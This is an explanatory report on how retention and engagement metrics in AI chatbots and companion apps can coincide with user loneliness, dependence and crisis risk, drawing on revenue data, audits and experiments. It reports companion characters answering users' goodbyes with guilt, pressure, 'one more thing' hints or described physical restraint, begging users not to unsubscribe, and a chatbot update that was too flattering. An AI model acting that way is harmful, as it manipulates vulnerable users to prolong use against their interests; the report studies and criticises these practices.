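# When retention signals in AI products are also signs of user vulnerability

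## What companies measure, why it predicts revenue, and what makes a user vulnerable

Retention is the share of users who are still using or paying for a product after a given time. AI chatbot companies track it closely, along with how often people return and how long they stay, because these measures predict revenue. Some of this behaviour may accompany loneliness, emotional dependence on the AI or a mental health crisis. The overlap is clearest in companion apps, which are built for friendship, romance or role-play with an AI character, but it also occurs in general-purpose chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT.

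A hypothetical user, Dana, opens a chatbot at ten every night, closes it around one in the morning and pays $10 on the first of each month. The company records timestamps, message counts and payments. Dana could be a translator who is writing a novel with the chatbot's help, sees friends at weekends and considers the subscription a bargain. Or Dana could be sleeping four hours a night and no longer answering friends' calls. The log would be the same in both cases, and a revenue forecast based on it would rank Dana among the best customers.

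### What the log contains

Engagement means the amount of use, which companies count in sessions, messages or minutes. Session length is hard to measure in typed conversations. A voice conversation has a running time, but a typed one has only timestamps, which don't show whether a user spent a ten-minute gap writing a reply or making tea. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, uses a rule of thumb. If the next message follows within a minute, the gap counts as time spent; otherwise the message counts for 15 seconds. If a user sends messages at 11:00:00, 11:00:40 and 11:05:00, the rule counts 40, 15 and 15 seconds, or 70 in all, though the user may have been reading and typing for the full five minutes. When the researchers compared the rule with the true length of voice conversations,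 its estimates tended to be too low. The rule would also undercount the time of users who write long, painful messages slowly.

Message counts avoid the guesswork, but they treat a one-word reply the same as a page of confession. In *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), OpenAI counted messages over 28-day windows and found that people sent 50% more a day six months after signing up than they had at the start. The same report classes anyone who has sent a message in the past seven days as active, so a person who asked a single question about a recipe counts the same as Dana.

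Return rate is the share of users who come back within a day or a week. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. It also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, because it says returning shows that the product is useful. It added that spending less time in the product is often a sign that the product worked. That is a fair point about session length, but in the return rate, a person who comes back every night because nobody else is awake counts the same as one who comes back because last night's advice was good.

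Companies use these figures to choose between versions of a product through A/B tests, which give random groups of users different versions and compare the results. For example, a company might have its chatbot end answers with a personal question for half of its users, then compare the share of each group that returns within a week. Because users are assigned at random, a difference too large to be due to chance must come from the question. The test can show that the question brings people back, but it doesn't show why they return.

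### From retention to revenue

Lifetime value is the total revenue a company expects from one user before that user leaves. Suppose a subscription costs *p* dollars a month and a share *r* of subscribers renews each month. From the average new subscriber the company collects *p* now, *p* × *r* next month, *p* × *r*² the month after, and so on. The series adds up to

lifetime value = *p* / (1 − *r*), that is, price × 1/(1 − monthly retention).

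At $10 a month and 80% monthly retention, expected revenue per subscriber is 10/0.2, or $50. At 90%, it is 10/0.1, or $100. Revenue doubles because half as many subscribers leave each month, which lengthens the average stay from five months to ten. Raising retention to 95% halves departures again and doubles expected revenue to $200. Each additional point of retention is therefore worth more than the one before it. Going from 80% to 81% adds $2.63 per subscriber, while going from 95% to 96% adds $50.

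Marketers usually use a slightly fuller formula. Marketing Dictionary's *Customer Lifetime Value* gives it as margin × retention ÷ (1 + discount rate − retention). This version uses profit instead of price, discounts later payments, and leaves out the first payment. With the first payment added back and a discount rate of 1% a month, Dana's $50 and $100 become about $48 and $92, so the value still nearly doubles.

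OpenAI has moved its own metrics in this direction and wants its staff to put short-term revenue ahead of a larger user base, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants Workers Focused on Revenue Growth Ahead of IPO* (2026). In the memo behind that report, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, makes "time-discounted revenue" the main metric, meaning expected future revenue converted to its value today. He describes weekly users as a proxy still one step away from revenue, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI筹备IPO* (2026), a Chinese account of Bloomberg's reporting. OpenAI has 1.2 billion weekly users, of whom 100 million pay. Brockman also recommends short horizons, such as six months, for most projects. Over six payments, the rise from 80% to 90% retention lifts revenue only from about $37 to $47, so the gain from retention depends a good deal on how far ahead a company counts revenue.

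This arithmetic assumes that the same share of customers leaves every month. The textbook appendix *Appendix A. Estimating Customer Lifetime Value (CLV)* makes this assumption but grants that the rate at which a group of customers leaves may change over time. One reason it can change is that customers differ. If half of all new subscribers renew at 60% a month and the other half at 95%, average retention in the first month is 77.5%, which the formula turns into $44 per person. But subscribers in the first group are actually worth $25 each and those in the second $200, for an average of $112.50. The second group brings in 89% of the money. Who those people are and why they stay therefore matters a great deal, but average retention doesn't show it.

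With a flat subscription, a company earns money when users renew, however much they use the product. Dana pays the same $10 for three hours a night as another subscriber pays for ten minutes, but uses more computing power, so if both renew, Dana may be the less profitable. With advertising, longer use can bring in more revenue because each additional answer can carry another ad. In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI announced American tests of ads beneath answers on its free tier and its $8-a-month Go tier. It also said that it does not optimise for time spent, and it barred ads from appearing near conversations about mental health. A user who seeks comfort in one conversation could still see ads in a later one about recipes.

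### Three kinds of vulnerability

"Vulnerable" covers several conditions, including emotional dependence, isolation and crisis risk, which develop at different speeds and require different kinds of help. They can occur together or separately, and researchers measure them with different instruments.

Emotional dependence means needing the AI for emotional support and feeling distress when it is unavailable. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) followed 981 adults who used ChatGPT daily for four weeks and asked them how much they agreed with five statements such as "Honestly, I always need the chatbot to be available." The researchers took the statements from a scale for dependence on other people and replaced the person with the chatbot, which may explain why some of them sound dramatic ("When the chatbot distances itself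 from me I feel an unbearable emptiness").

A newer questionnaire, the LLM-D12, separates practical reliance from companionship. *Adaptation and Validation of the Turkish Version of the Large Language Model Dependency Scale* (2026) lists its items in English. One practical item is "Without it, I feel less confident when making decisions", and one companionship item is "I interact with it as if it were a genuine companion". *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency Scale* (2026) includes a companionship item stating that the AI helps the user feel less alone. A contented customer might well agree with that, and agreement raises the dependency score whether or not anything is wrong. Attachment need not be harmful, and *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026), which developed a scale for emotional bonds with AI, also asked participants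 about flourishing.

Problematic use is use that a person finds hard to control and that harms sleep, work or relationships. Researchers usually measure it with the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale, which has 11 statements rated from one to five. In a sample of 301 adults, *Adaptation Study of the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale into Turkish* (2026) found that the statements together measure one thing. Most of them concern loss of control or its consequences, such as failed attempts to cut down, lost sleep, or hiding the extent of one's use from family. But one reads "I progressively spend more time on the chatbot", and judging by OpenAI's message counts, growing use is normal among people who have had an account for six months. Two or three of the 11 statements effectively report engagement, so a study that compares minutes of use with scores on this scale is partly comparing two measures of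 engagement.

Fang and colleagues measured both how lonely people feel and how much social contact they have. For loneliness, they used eight statements from the UCLA Loneliness Scale, such as "There is no one I can turn to," which people rate from "never" to "often." For social contact, they used the six-item Lubben Social Network Scale, which asks, for instance, how many friends a person has seen or heard from in the past week, with answers from none to nine or more. The two scores can differ, because how lonely people feel doesn't depend only on how many friends they have. A chatbot's usage log doesn't record how many friends a user has, so a company that wants to know about isolation has to ask its users or infer it from what they write.

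Crisis risk is the chance that a user is suicidal, psychotic, manic or otherwise in acute danger. The usual way to measure it is clinical screening. The PHQ-9, a nine-question depression form widely used in medicine, ends by asking how often in the past two weeks the person has had thoughts of being better off dead or of self-harm, and a worrying answer calls for a fuller assessment by a clinician. Crises can develop within days, so a person in danger may be a new user with almost no retention history. Dependence takes longer to form, so there is more usage history to examine.

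Questionnaires cover only the people who fill them in, so companies also use classifiers, which are programs that label conversations automatically. Phang and colleagues built 25 of them by giving a language model all or part of a conversation and a question about it, such as whether the user is seeking companionship or is distressed because the chatbot was unavailable. Five broad classifiers (loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem and possible dependence) screen the whole conversation, and the twenty narrower ones run only if a relevant broad one is triggered. None of the 25 targets suicide, psychosis or mania. The researchers consider the results useful for describing general patterns but too imprecise for judging an individual conversation.

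Length distorts these labels as well. In the four-week experiment, one positive message was enough to label a whole conversation, so a long conversation had more chances to set off a false alarm. Phang and colleagues worked out a correction. If a conversation has *N* labelled messages, of which *m* are positive, and an ordinary conversation has *K*, the corrected score is the chance that a random draw of *K* messages includes at least one positive:

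score = 1 − C(*N* − *m*, *K*) / C(*N*, *K*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to pick *b* items from *a*. With *K* at ten, one positive in a ten-message conversation scores 1, while one positive among forty messages scores only 0.25. The correction lowered the scores of the heaviest users somewhat and left the overall pattern much as it was. Without such a check, a company could find that its heaviest users look the most troubled partly because they have typed the most.

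### Why the signals might coincide

A marker is a measurable behaviour that is more common among people with a condition, whether or not it causes the condition. If lonely users send more messages after midnight than other users do, midnight messages are a marker of loneliness. A user might become lonely because staying up leaves them too tired to see anyone, or might stay up because their evenings are empty, and the timestamps would be the same either way. A marker that works in one group also may not work in another. Fang and colleagues cite research on online games in which deeply involved players fared better than lonely people who played casually.

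Vulnerable people may simply use the product more. Someone with few friends has free evenings and good reason to want conversation, and a chatbot is available at any hour. If this fully explains their heavy use, then it is a sign of vulnerability but not a cause of it. The product might even be helping, and limiting Dana's hours would take away a comfort without easing the loneliness.

Use may instead make people worse off. Someone who spends three hours a night with a chatbot is probably taking that time from sleep or friends. If so, a person could start out well and become isolated through the product, and cutting down would help. The best test would be to randomly assign people different amounts of use. Fang and colleagues randomised the kind of chatbot and the topic of conversation but let people choose how long to stay beyond a five-minute daily minimum, so the link they report between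 longer use and worse outcomes could run in either direction.

The remaining possibility is that a company has unintentionally tuned its product towards what vulnerable people respond to. In an invented example, a company tests a warmer, more flattering version on 10,000 users, 500 of them isolated. The return rate among isolated users rises from 40% to 80%, which brings back 200 more people. The other 9,500 find the flattery slightly irritating, and their return rate falls by one percentage point, a loss of 95. The company sees a net gain of 105 users and releases the new version to everybody, although it did worse with 95% of the people who tried it. The headline result does not show that the gain came from isolated users. OpenAI has said that a 2025 update made its model too agreeable. It withdrew the update and then changed how it uses feedback. *Always Want to Use it for Everything*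 (2026) asked young adults whether each of 15 features raised or lowered their use of AI chatbots, though people may not notice an effect that an A/B test would detect.

All three can be true of one person. Dana might start using a chatbot after a divorce, lose touch with friends because of late nights on the app, and then receive an update the company chose because people like Dana came back more often in its A/B test. Fang and colleagues cite earlier research that found loneliness to be both a cause and an effect of problematic internet use. Phang and colleagues report that it can also be hard to tell whether a chatbot pushes someone into emotional use or enables what the person already wanted.

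## How companion apps earn money from attachment

Companion apps sell a relationship, so a user's attachment can bring in money more directly than it does for a general-purpose chatbot. Most are free to start. Their makers earn money from subscriptions, paid features, virtual currency and advertising, and each source rewards a somewhat different behaviour.

### What users pay for

Companion apps that charge a subscription earn more from users who stay subscribed longer. MiniMax, the Chinese company behind the companion app Talkie and its domestic version Xingye, collects the fee upfront and doesn't refund it, so its subscription income depends on renewals rather than hours of use. Users who would miss a character seem more likely to renew.

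Companies often let anyone talk to a companion for free but reserve the most intimate features, such as sexual conversation, for subscribers (Muldoon and Mullally, 2025, *Me, myself and AI*). Memory can also be a paid feature. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) tested five companion apps. One of them, Paradot, notified the user that the character was forming memories and showed an offer to upgrade when the user tapped to read them. Companies that charge for these features benefit when users let the relationship turn romantic or confide in the character. Memory is worth more to someone who has told the character a great deal, and that person also has more to lose by switching to another app.

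All five apps have a virtual currency that users spend on things such as clothes for the character or more AI-generated images. Replika, Linky and Paradot reward users with free currency for opening the app each day, and any leftover coins are another reason to return. Linky also lets users spend its currency on random draws of cards that vary in rarity, which Rauh and colleagues class as gambling.

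MiniMax earns ad revenue when a user views or clicks on an ad. HiWaifu, another of the five apps, plays an unskippable full-screen video ad every time the user opens a chat. Someone who opens the chat ten times a day sees ten of these ads, while someone who talks for three hours in one session may see only one. Whether a company earns more ad revenue from long conversations or frequent ones therefore depends on where it puts the ads.

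*Mapping the Parasocial AI Market* (Qian, Izumikawa et al., 2025) reports that some platforms also pay the people who create popular characters, with payment based on measures such as message count. A creator paid this way earns more from a character that people find hard to leave.

### Users, hours and dollars

Muldoon and Mullally estimate that English-language companion apps had more than 68 million monthly users and 16 million daily users in October 2025. These figures count someone who uses two apps as two users. Roughly a quarter of monthly users open an app on an average day.

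Estimates of the time people spend on companion platforms vary widely. Character.AI, one of the largest, said in 2023 that its active users spent up to two hours a day with its characters. Qian and colleagues collected web traffic for 110 platforms in early 2025. On platforms that mix uses such as friendship, romance and practical help, the average visit lasted six minutes and the average user came 16 times a month, or about an hour and a half in total. On romantic and sexual sites, visits averaged five minutes and users came only three times a month. Web traffic data includes people who visit once and never return, and it mostly excludes phone apps. The mixed group also includes Snapchat, where the AI companion is one feature of a social network, so some of the 16 visits may not have involved AI.

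Companion apps earn modest revenue for the size of their audience. By July 2025, users worldwide had spent $221 million on them, according to estimates from the analytics firm Appfigures in Business Ghana's *AI companion apps on track* (2025). Users had downloaded the apps 220 million times, so they spent about a dollar per download. The top tenth of apps earned 89% of the revenue.

According to MiniMax's draft prospectus for its Hong Kong share listing, its companion app, Talkie/Xingye, averaged 20 million monthly users in the first nine months of 2025. It brought in $18.75 million, or about ten cents a month per monthly user. Advertising supplied $11.2 million, subscriptions $6.6 million and virtual currency $1 million. About 1.39 million users paid, spending an average of $5 each over the nine months, which is less than one month of ChatGPT's $8 tier. People opened the app on 51 million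 new devices in that time, so fewer than 3% of those who tried it can have paid.

The average could be low even if a small group of payers spent heavily. If 5% of those payers had spent $50 each, they would have accounted for 46% of the spending, and the rest would have averaged about $3. Gambling revenue is often concentrated like this, but MiniMax's averages can't show whether companion revenue is too. These figures also don't break payers down by hours of use, loneliness or attachment. Qian and colleagues found revenue data for only 4% of the companies that sell romantic or sexual companions, 20% of those with mixed uses and a third of those that offer emotional support.

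Conversation is also expensive to provide. MiniMax's consumer products include Talkie and a video generator, and the company kept less than five cents of each dollar they earned after computing and other direct costs. With margins this thin, the subscribers who use these products most could cost the company more than they pay. MiniMax plans to raise revenue per user.

### How the apps answer a goodbye

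People often say goodbye to a companion before they close the app, which gives the app a chance to reply. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found a farewell in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12% of those with Flourish, a wellness companion. The share rose with the length of the conversation and passed half in the longest ones, so the people who talk longest are the most likely to see the app's reply.

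The researchers then audited the replies of six companion apps. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, play the user through four exchanges of small talk, followed by a stock goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now." They collected 200 replies from each app, and two of the researchers judged which were emotionally manipulative. The share was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI, 13.5% for Chai and zero for Flourish. The paper's headline average of 37.4% excludes Flourish. Including it lowers the average to 31%.

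The business model may not fully explain the other apps' replies. Flourish is a public benefit corporation and sold no premium extras at the time, but PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai all carried ads, and Chai had the lowest rate of the five. On some apps the researchers talked to popular characters. Users create these characters on Character.AI, so a possessive reply may have come from a character written to be possessive. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether companies intended these replies or know how common they are.

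The manipulative replies fell into six types. The most common suggested that the user was leaving too soon. Others expressed hurt at being abandoned, demanded an answer, hinted at something the user would miss, or described the character physically stopping the user from going. A few carried on as if the user had not said goodbye.

The researchers tested whether such replies work in three preregistered experiments, meaning they filed their plans before collecting data. In the first, 1,161 adults chatted for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie, built on GPT-4. The program then had them send a goodbye, and Jessie answered with a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies, chosen at random. Participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. The table shows the average results and the intention to quit that a different group reported in the third experiment.

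| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Seconds spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Neutral farewell | – | 16 | 0.23 | 46 |
| Hint at something the user will miss | 16% | 98 | 3.60 | 43 |
| Physical restraint | 13% | 63 | 1.59 | 74 |
| Pressure to answer | 20% | 55 | 1.46 | 60 |
| Leaving too soon | 34% | 43 | 0.98 | 48 |
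| Hurt at being abandoned | 21% | 42 | 0.93 | 70 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | 3% | not tested | not tested | not tested |

All five replies raised the time spent, the messages sent and the words written. The most effective was the hint, in which Jessie said there was "one more thing" to say before the user left. It raised the number of messages by a factor of more than 14, which is the paper's best-known result. But the neutral farewell drew almost no messages, so the absolute increase was only about three messages and 82 seconds. If the hint worked equally well every night, it would add about eight hours a year. The experiment tested only one goodbye, however, and people might well tire of the hint.

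Participants also rated how angry, curious or guilty the reply made them feel, and how much they had expected to enjoy continuing. Curiosity helped explain why people stayed after the hint. Angrier participants sent more messages and wrote more words after each of the five replies, but did not stay longer, which fits a short, irritated retort. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained any of the increases. The researchers randomly assigned the replies but not the feelings, which participants reported afterwards, so the evidence for these explanations is weaker than the evidence that the replies prolonged use.

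The second experiment, with 1,160 people, gives stronger evidence about enjoyment. It compared the hint with a neutral farewell after either five or 15 minutes of chat. The hint raised curiosity from just over 50 to 68 on a 100-point scale, while expected enjoyment stayed at about 57. Chat length made no difference to the effect. Since the hint worked after only five minutes, it evidently doesn't require attachment. The experiment can't show how someone who has talked to the same character every night for a year would react.

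The messages people sent after saying goodbye also suggest that many of them still wanted to leave, though a company that counted only messages would record these as engagement. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 conversations from the first experiment in which the participant had sent at least one more message. In three-quarters of them, the participant repeated that they were leaving, and in 43% the participant replied politely. After Jessie described grabbing the user by the arm, one participant offered to come back after eight in the evening.

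Some of these replies may drive customers away. In the third experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange from an invented companion app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it. Replies that described physical restraint, expressed hurt or pressed the user to answer all made people more inclined to quit and to warn others about the app. The hint, which was the most effective way of keeping users, had no significant effect on either measure, although people did rate it as more manipulative than a neutral reply. The experiment measured the stated intentions of people reading about an app they didn't use, and did not track whether anyone quit or stopped paying.

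### An audit of five apps

In November 2025, Rauh and colleagues examined the parts of companion apps other than the replies, from the sign-up screens to the steps for cancelling a subscription. They started with more than 130 apps, kept those that simulate relationships and let people customise the character, and chose the five with the most users: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. These criteria excluded Character.AI and Talkie.

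The researchers looked for dark patterns, which they define as interface designs that, intentionally or not, benefit the designer at the user's expense by manipulating information or choices. One researcher followed a script and recorded the screen while signing up, while using the free version, and after buying some currency and a subscription. The whole team coded the sign-up recordings. Two people independently coded each app's later recordings, then met to merge their notes and record any disagreements.

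The coders counted 276 dark patterns. Of these, 87 involved missing, unclear or misleading information and 100 involved the way the app presented choices. The other 89 fitted neither group, and the coders disagreed about 11 of them. They also recorded 171 instances of anthropomorphism, or presenting the AI as human. In 61 of these the character appeared to have inner states such as emotions or hunger, and in 46 it appeared able to act in the physical world, for instance by going out for coffee with the user.

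Many of the dark patterns appear where the app asks for payment. The coders made 15 notes about subscription pages and 20 about ads for subscriptions inside the apps. A typical example is a large "subscribe" button next to a small "X" for declining. Linky puts its daily gift of currency on the subscription screen, so users see the prices whenever they collect it. Other designs use the user's relationship with the companion. Replika shows the companion in the background of its subscription screens, and the character responds warmly when the user buys something for it. Replika, Linky and Paradot also give the relationship a level that rises as the user does certain things. Higher levels unlock features such as greater "intimacy".

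When the researchers told each character that they were about to unsubscribe and delete the app, Nomi's character begged them to stay and Replika's asked why. HiWaifu's reply was slightly guilt-inducing but ended with the character walking away. Paradot sent only a picture of its character with a blank expression. These were single messages, so they can't show how often each app responds this way.

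The totals are hard to interpret because the audit doesn't compare companion apps with other products. Other apps also have large "subscribe" buttons, and free mobile games, for example, might have scored just as high. The counts also depend on how many screens the researchers visited and how each coder distinguished marketing from manipulation.

An audit of screens also cannot show how the designs affect users. AI Accountability Lab's *AI Companions* (2026), a policy brief from the same team, acknowledges that it is difficult to confirm how far the designs succeed in manipulating anyone. The brief nevertheless treats the use of known dark patterns as sufficient evidence of the designers' intent. The audit does not support that inference, because its definition of a dark pattern does not depend on intent. The researchers also searched almost 14,000 app-store reviews and found complaints about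 hidden prices and missing paid features. Among the reviews they judged relevant to human-like design, more were favourable than unfavourable, so some customers evidently like the realism that the audit counts as a risk.

### Replika's charge for erotic messages

In 2020, Replika used OpenAI's language model, and it became more popular during the pandemic. Many users fell in love with their companions, and sexual conversations were common. After Replika began charging for erotic messages, distressed users wrote on forums that they needed their companions to manage depression, anxiety and suicidal tendencies, according to Steven Adler, who worked on safety and policy research at OpenAI (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025, *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, *New York Times*).

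Before the charge, these people might have appeared in a usage log only as frequent users of a sexual feature. The charge gave them a reason to explain what the feature meant to them. It isn't clear from their posts whether the app was harming them, because someone who says they need a companion to manage depression may be dependent on it, helped by it, or both. OpenAI's staff disagreed about what to do. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher, thought it was risky to let Replika use the company's model. When she tested the model with questions about suicidal thoughts and eating disorders, it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Others argued that adults should be free to do as they liked. The two companies eventually stopped working together.

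Adler's account is a recollection of forum posts, and upset people are more likely to post. It doesn't include how many users relied on Replika in this way or what share of them went on to pay. If most paid, the company was in effect charging them for their dependence, but if most couldn't afford it, the company lost them as customers for that feature and they went without something they said they needed.

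### Does attachment predict payment?

Evidence that attachment goes with heavier use is considerably better than evidence that it goes with payment. In Fang and colleagues' four-week experiment, heavier users of ChatGPT also tended to be more emotionally dependent on it. The goodbye experiments showed that emotional language can prolong a conversation, even among people with no attachment to the character, but neither result concerns purchases.

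The gap between use and payment matters less when an app earns money from advertising. If attached users open the app more often and see an ad each time, they bring in more revenue without spending any money. Advertising supplied 60% of the revenue of Talkie and Xingye, so for apps like these, evidence about use is fairly good evidence about income.

Subscriptions and virtual currency require a separate decision to buy, and the link between attachment and that decision is mostly inferred. Someone who would grieve for a character is plausibly slower to cancel. Replika's use of the companion on its payment screens suggests that its designers expect affection to help sales, but Rauh and colleagues did not measure whether it does, and De Freitas and colleagues measured minutes, messages and intentions rather than payments. Some attached users may also spend nothing, such as a lonely teenager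 who has no bank card and uses the free version every evening, while a curious adult who never becomes attached may pay for a month and not return.

A company could test whether attachment predicts payment using its existing records and one short questionnaire. It could measure attachment in a random sample of users after their first month, then compare renewals six months later among people who had used the app for the same number of hours. Without matching users by hours, attachment might appear to predict payment only because attached people use the app more. If the more attached users still renewed more often, attachment would predict payment beyond what hours of use can explain.

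## What social media logs showed about problematic use

Social media companies could run a test of this kind years before companion apps became popular, because they had detailed logs and could ask the same users whether the product was hurting them. Facebook did so in 2018, though it asked about problematic use instead of attachment and looked at activity instead of renewals. Activity is closely tied to Facebook's income. Its parent company, Meta, earns nearly all its revenue from advertising and must keep people using its platforms to maintain that revenue, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Defendant’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026).

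### Matching a survey to the logs

Cheng, Burke and Davis (2019), in *Understanding Perceptions of Problematic Facebook Use*, surveyed 20,505 American users and matched their answers to Facebook's records of their activity over the previous four weeks. All three researchers worked at Facebook. They counted a person's use as problematic only if the person reported both harm from it and trouble controlling it.

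Respondents met the harm criterion if they said Facebook hurt their relationships "very much", made them lose sleep "very often" or "always", hurt their work or school performance "greatly", or had a "very negative" effect on their life. They met the control criterion if they reported little or no control over their time on the site, or were very concerned about missing posts. The second option is rather loose, because someone who chooses to stay up late and worries about missing posts could meet both criteria without feeling any loss of control.

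By this definition, 3.1% of American users had problematic use, after the researchers weighted the sample by age, gender and time spent. They called this an upper bound because stricter definitions require more symptoms.

People under 25 were almost twice as likely as others to report problems, and people who reported problems had 29% more Facebook friends. Either difference might explain heavier use, so the researchers compared people of similar age, gender, friend count and length of membership. The table shows the differences that remained. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. The percentage for late-night sessions comes from slides by Cheng (2019), also titled *Understanding Perceptions of Problematic Facebook Use*.

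| Measure | Users reporting problems, compared with similar users | Size of *d* |
|---|---:|---:|
| Total time on Facebook | 21.6% more | 0.28 |
| Number of sessions | 13.5% more | 0.16 |
| Share of sessions between midnight and 4 a.m. | 22% larger | 0.16 |
| Share of time in the News Feed | 7.7% smaller | 0.18 |
| Messages sent | 62.7% more | 0.20 |
| Notifications received | 27.4% more | 0.15 |
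| Temporary deactivation of the account | 2.6 times as likely | 0.16 |
| How valuable they found their time on Facebook | 9.1% higher | 0.24 |

People with problematic use probably spent about 12% more time in the News Feed than similar users did, because the feed's share of their time was only 7.7% smaller and their total time was 21.6% larger. Cheng and colleagues, however, thought the figures for messages and the feed contradicted the popular image of people trapped in hours of scrolling.

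### Why the two groups overlap

If users without problems averaged 60 minutes a day, users with problems would average 73, and a *d* of 0.28 implies a standard deviation of about 46 minutes. The 13-minute gap is small compared with the differences within each group. If time followed a bell curve in both groups, the two curves would share 89% of their area. If we picked one person at random from each group, the person with problems would be the heavier user 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

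If a company flagged everyone whose use of the site exceeded that of 90% of users without problems, it would catch only 16% of users with problems. In a population of 10,000, of whom 310 had problems, it would flag 49 of the 310 along with 969 users without problems. Real usage has a longer tail than a bell curve, so people with problems may be more concentrated among the very heaviest users, but averages can't show whether they are.

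A larger percentage gap doesn't necessarily separate the groups better. The gap in messages was almost three times the gap in time, but its effect size (*d*) was smaller because the number of messages varies so much from person to person. Time spent also doesn't predict which gender is more likely to report problems. Women in the sample spent 16% more time on Facebook than men, but men were 1.4 times as likely to report problems.

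People who had recently gone through a breakup were 2.4 times as likely to report problems, and people who had moved to a new city were about twice as likely. If 3% of other users have problems, about 7% of people with a recent breakup do, so more than nine in ten still don't. The breakup may have led people to message friends for support or look at an ex's profile late at night, but heavy use may also have contributed to the breakup. The survey measured breakups and problems at the same time, so it can't show which came first.

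### The users who valued it more also left more often

People who reported problematic use found their time on Facebook more valuable than similar users did. Cheng and colleagues considered whether these people were justifying their habits, but doubted it because the group did not rate their interactions as more meaningful. A person may get value from a product and still feel unable to control their use of it.

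They were also 2.6 times as likely to have deactivated their accounts in the previous month. Everyone in the survey had since come back, so a monthly retention figure would have counted them all as retained. The survey missed people who had quit for good, and problems may have been more common among them.

A 2023 Instagram presentation, quoted by the US District Court for the Northern District of California, similarly called problematic use a cause of "churn", the industry's word for losing users. It reported that teenagers whose use interfered with their lives were 2.1 times as likely to delete the app. Some users at risk are therefore poor prospects for long-term retention, even if they look like excellent customers until they leave. A company planning several years ahead might have a financial reason to help them cut down, but the presentation gives only a correlation and doesn't establish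 that reducing problematic use would keep them.

### How well people report their own use

Researchers without access to a company's logs usually ask people how much they use a product, but the answers are not very accurate. When 49,934 people in 15 countries answered common survey questions about their Facebook use, even the best of ten questions correlated with the server logs at only *r* = 0.42, which means the answers explained about 18% of the variation in logged use. People overestimated their time and underestimated their number of visits. Heavy users, teenagers and young adults were especially likely to misreport their time. This matters because many studies recruit students and because heavy users are of most interest.

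Random errors in self-reported time make a real relationship look weaker. If logged time and loneliness truly correlated at 0.30, a survey using the best question would find a correlation of about 0.13 (0.30 × 0.42). But the errors may not be random. People who feel guilty about their time online might exaggerate their hours and also report feeling worse, which would create a link where none exists or enlarge a real one. Self-reports can therefore bias a study's results in either direction, and adding participants won't correct the bias.

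*Mindsets Matter* (Ernala, Burke and colleagues, 2022) used both logged and self-reported time on Facebook for 29,284 users. Participants answered six questions about well-being, including how lonely they felt, and rated from 0 to 10 how good Facebook was for them and for society. Each additional 54 minutes of logged time a day was associated with well-being about 0.04 points lower on a five-point scale. The association was less than a third as strong with self-reported time. Random error in the self-reported times would have roughly this effect.

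The relationship between time on Facebook and well-being also depended on what people thought of the site. Self-reported time had no significant link with well-being among people who thought Facebook was very good, but was associated with lower well-being among those who thought it was moderately bad. The pattern was weaker for logged time, and the link stayed negative even among people who thought Facebook was very good. Disapproving of Facebook might make time on it feel worse, or people might have come to disapprove of it because of how their time on it felt.

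These effects are very small, and only about 2% of the people invited took the survey. Those who did spent more than twice as much time on Facebook as a random sample of users. Answering the question about time first raised well-being scores by 1.9%, or about 0.06 points, which is more than the difference associated with an extra 54 minutes a day.

### Separating habit from preference

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) tested whether heavy users of social media want to spend as much time on it as they do, which neither a log nor a questionnaire about well-being can settle. In 2020, about 2,000 American adults installed an app that recorded their screen time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, so the results did not depend on their memory.

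The economists define addiction as habit formation combined with a self-control problem. Habit formation means that use today increases the desire to use tomorrow. A self-control problem means that people use more than they would have chosen in advance. Because someone can be happy with a habit, such as reading the news every morning, the economists designed a separate treatment for each component.

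To measure habit, the researchers paid a randomly chosen group of participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. After the payments stopped, the group still used the apps 19 minutes a day less over the next three weeks and 12 minutes a day less over the three after that. Without a habit, their use should have returned to normal once the payments ended.

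To measure self-control, researchers gave a random group a tool for setting daily time limits on each app. A new limit took effect the next day, and in most cases the user could not immediately override it. Use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks, and 78% of participants kept limits that restricted their use through the final weeks. People who already used the apps as much as they wanted would have had no reason to set such limits. On average, participants were willing to give up $4.20 for three more weeks with the tool.

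The 22-minute figure understates the long-run effect, because using the apps more today also makes people use them more later. Allcott and colleagues combined the two results in a mathematical model and estimated that without self-control problems, people would eventually use the apps 48 minutes (31%) less per day. The estimate depends on simplifying assumptions, including that a habit fades by the same proportion in each period. They also assumed that the limits removed self-control problems entirely, which probably makes the estimate too low.

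Individuals differed widely from the average. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a later account of the experiment, reports that self-control problems added less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. Two people with identical hours could therefore want very different amounts of change. To set limits, people had to decide how much time they wanted to spend, which the usage figures alone did not show.

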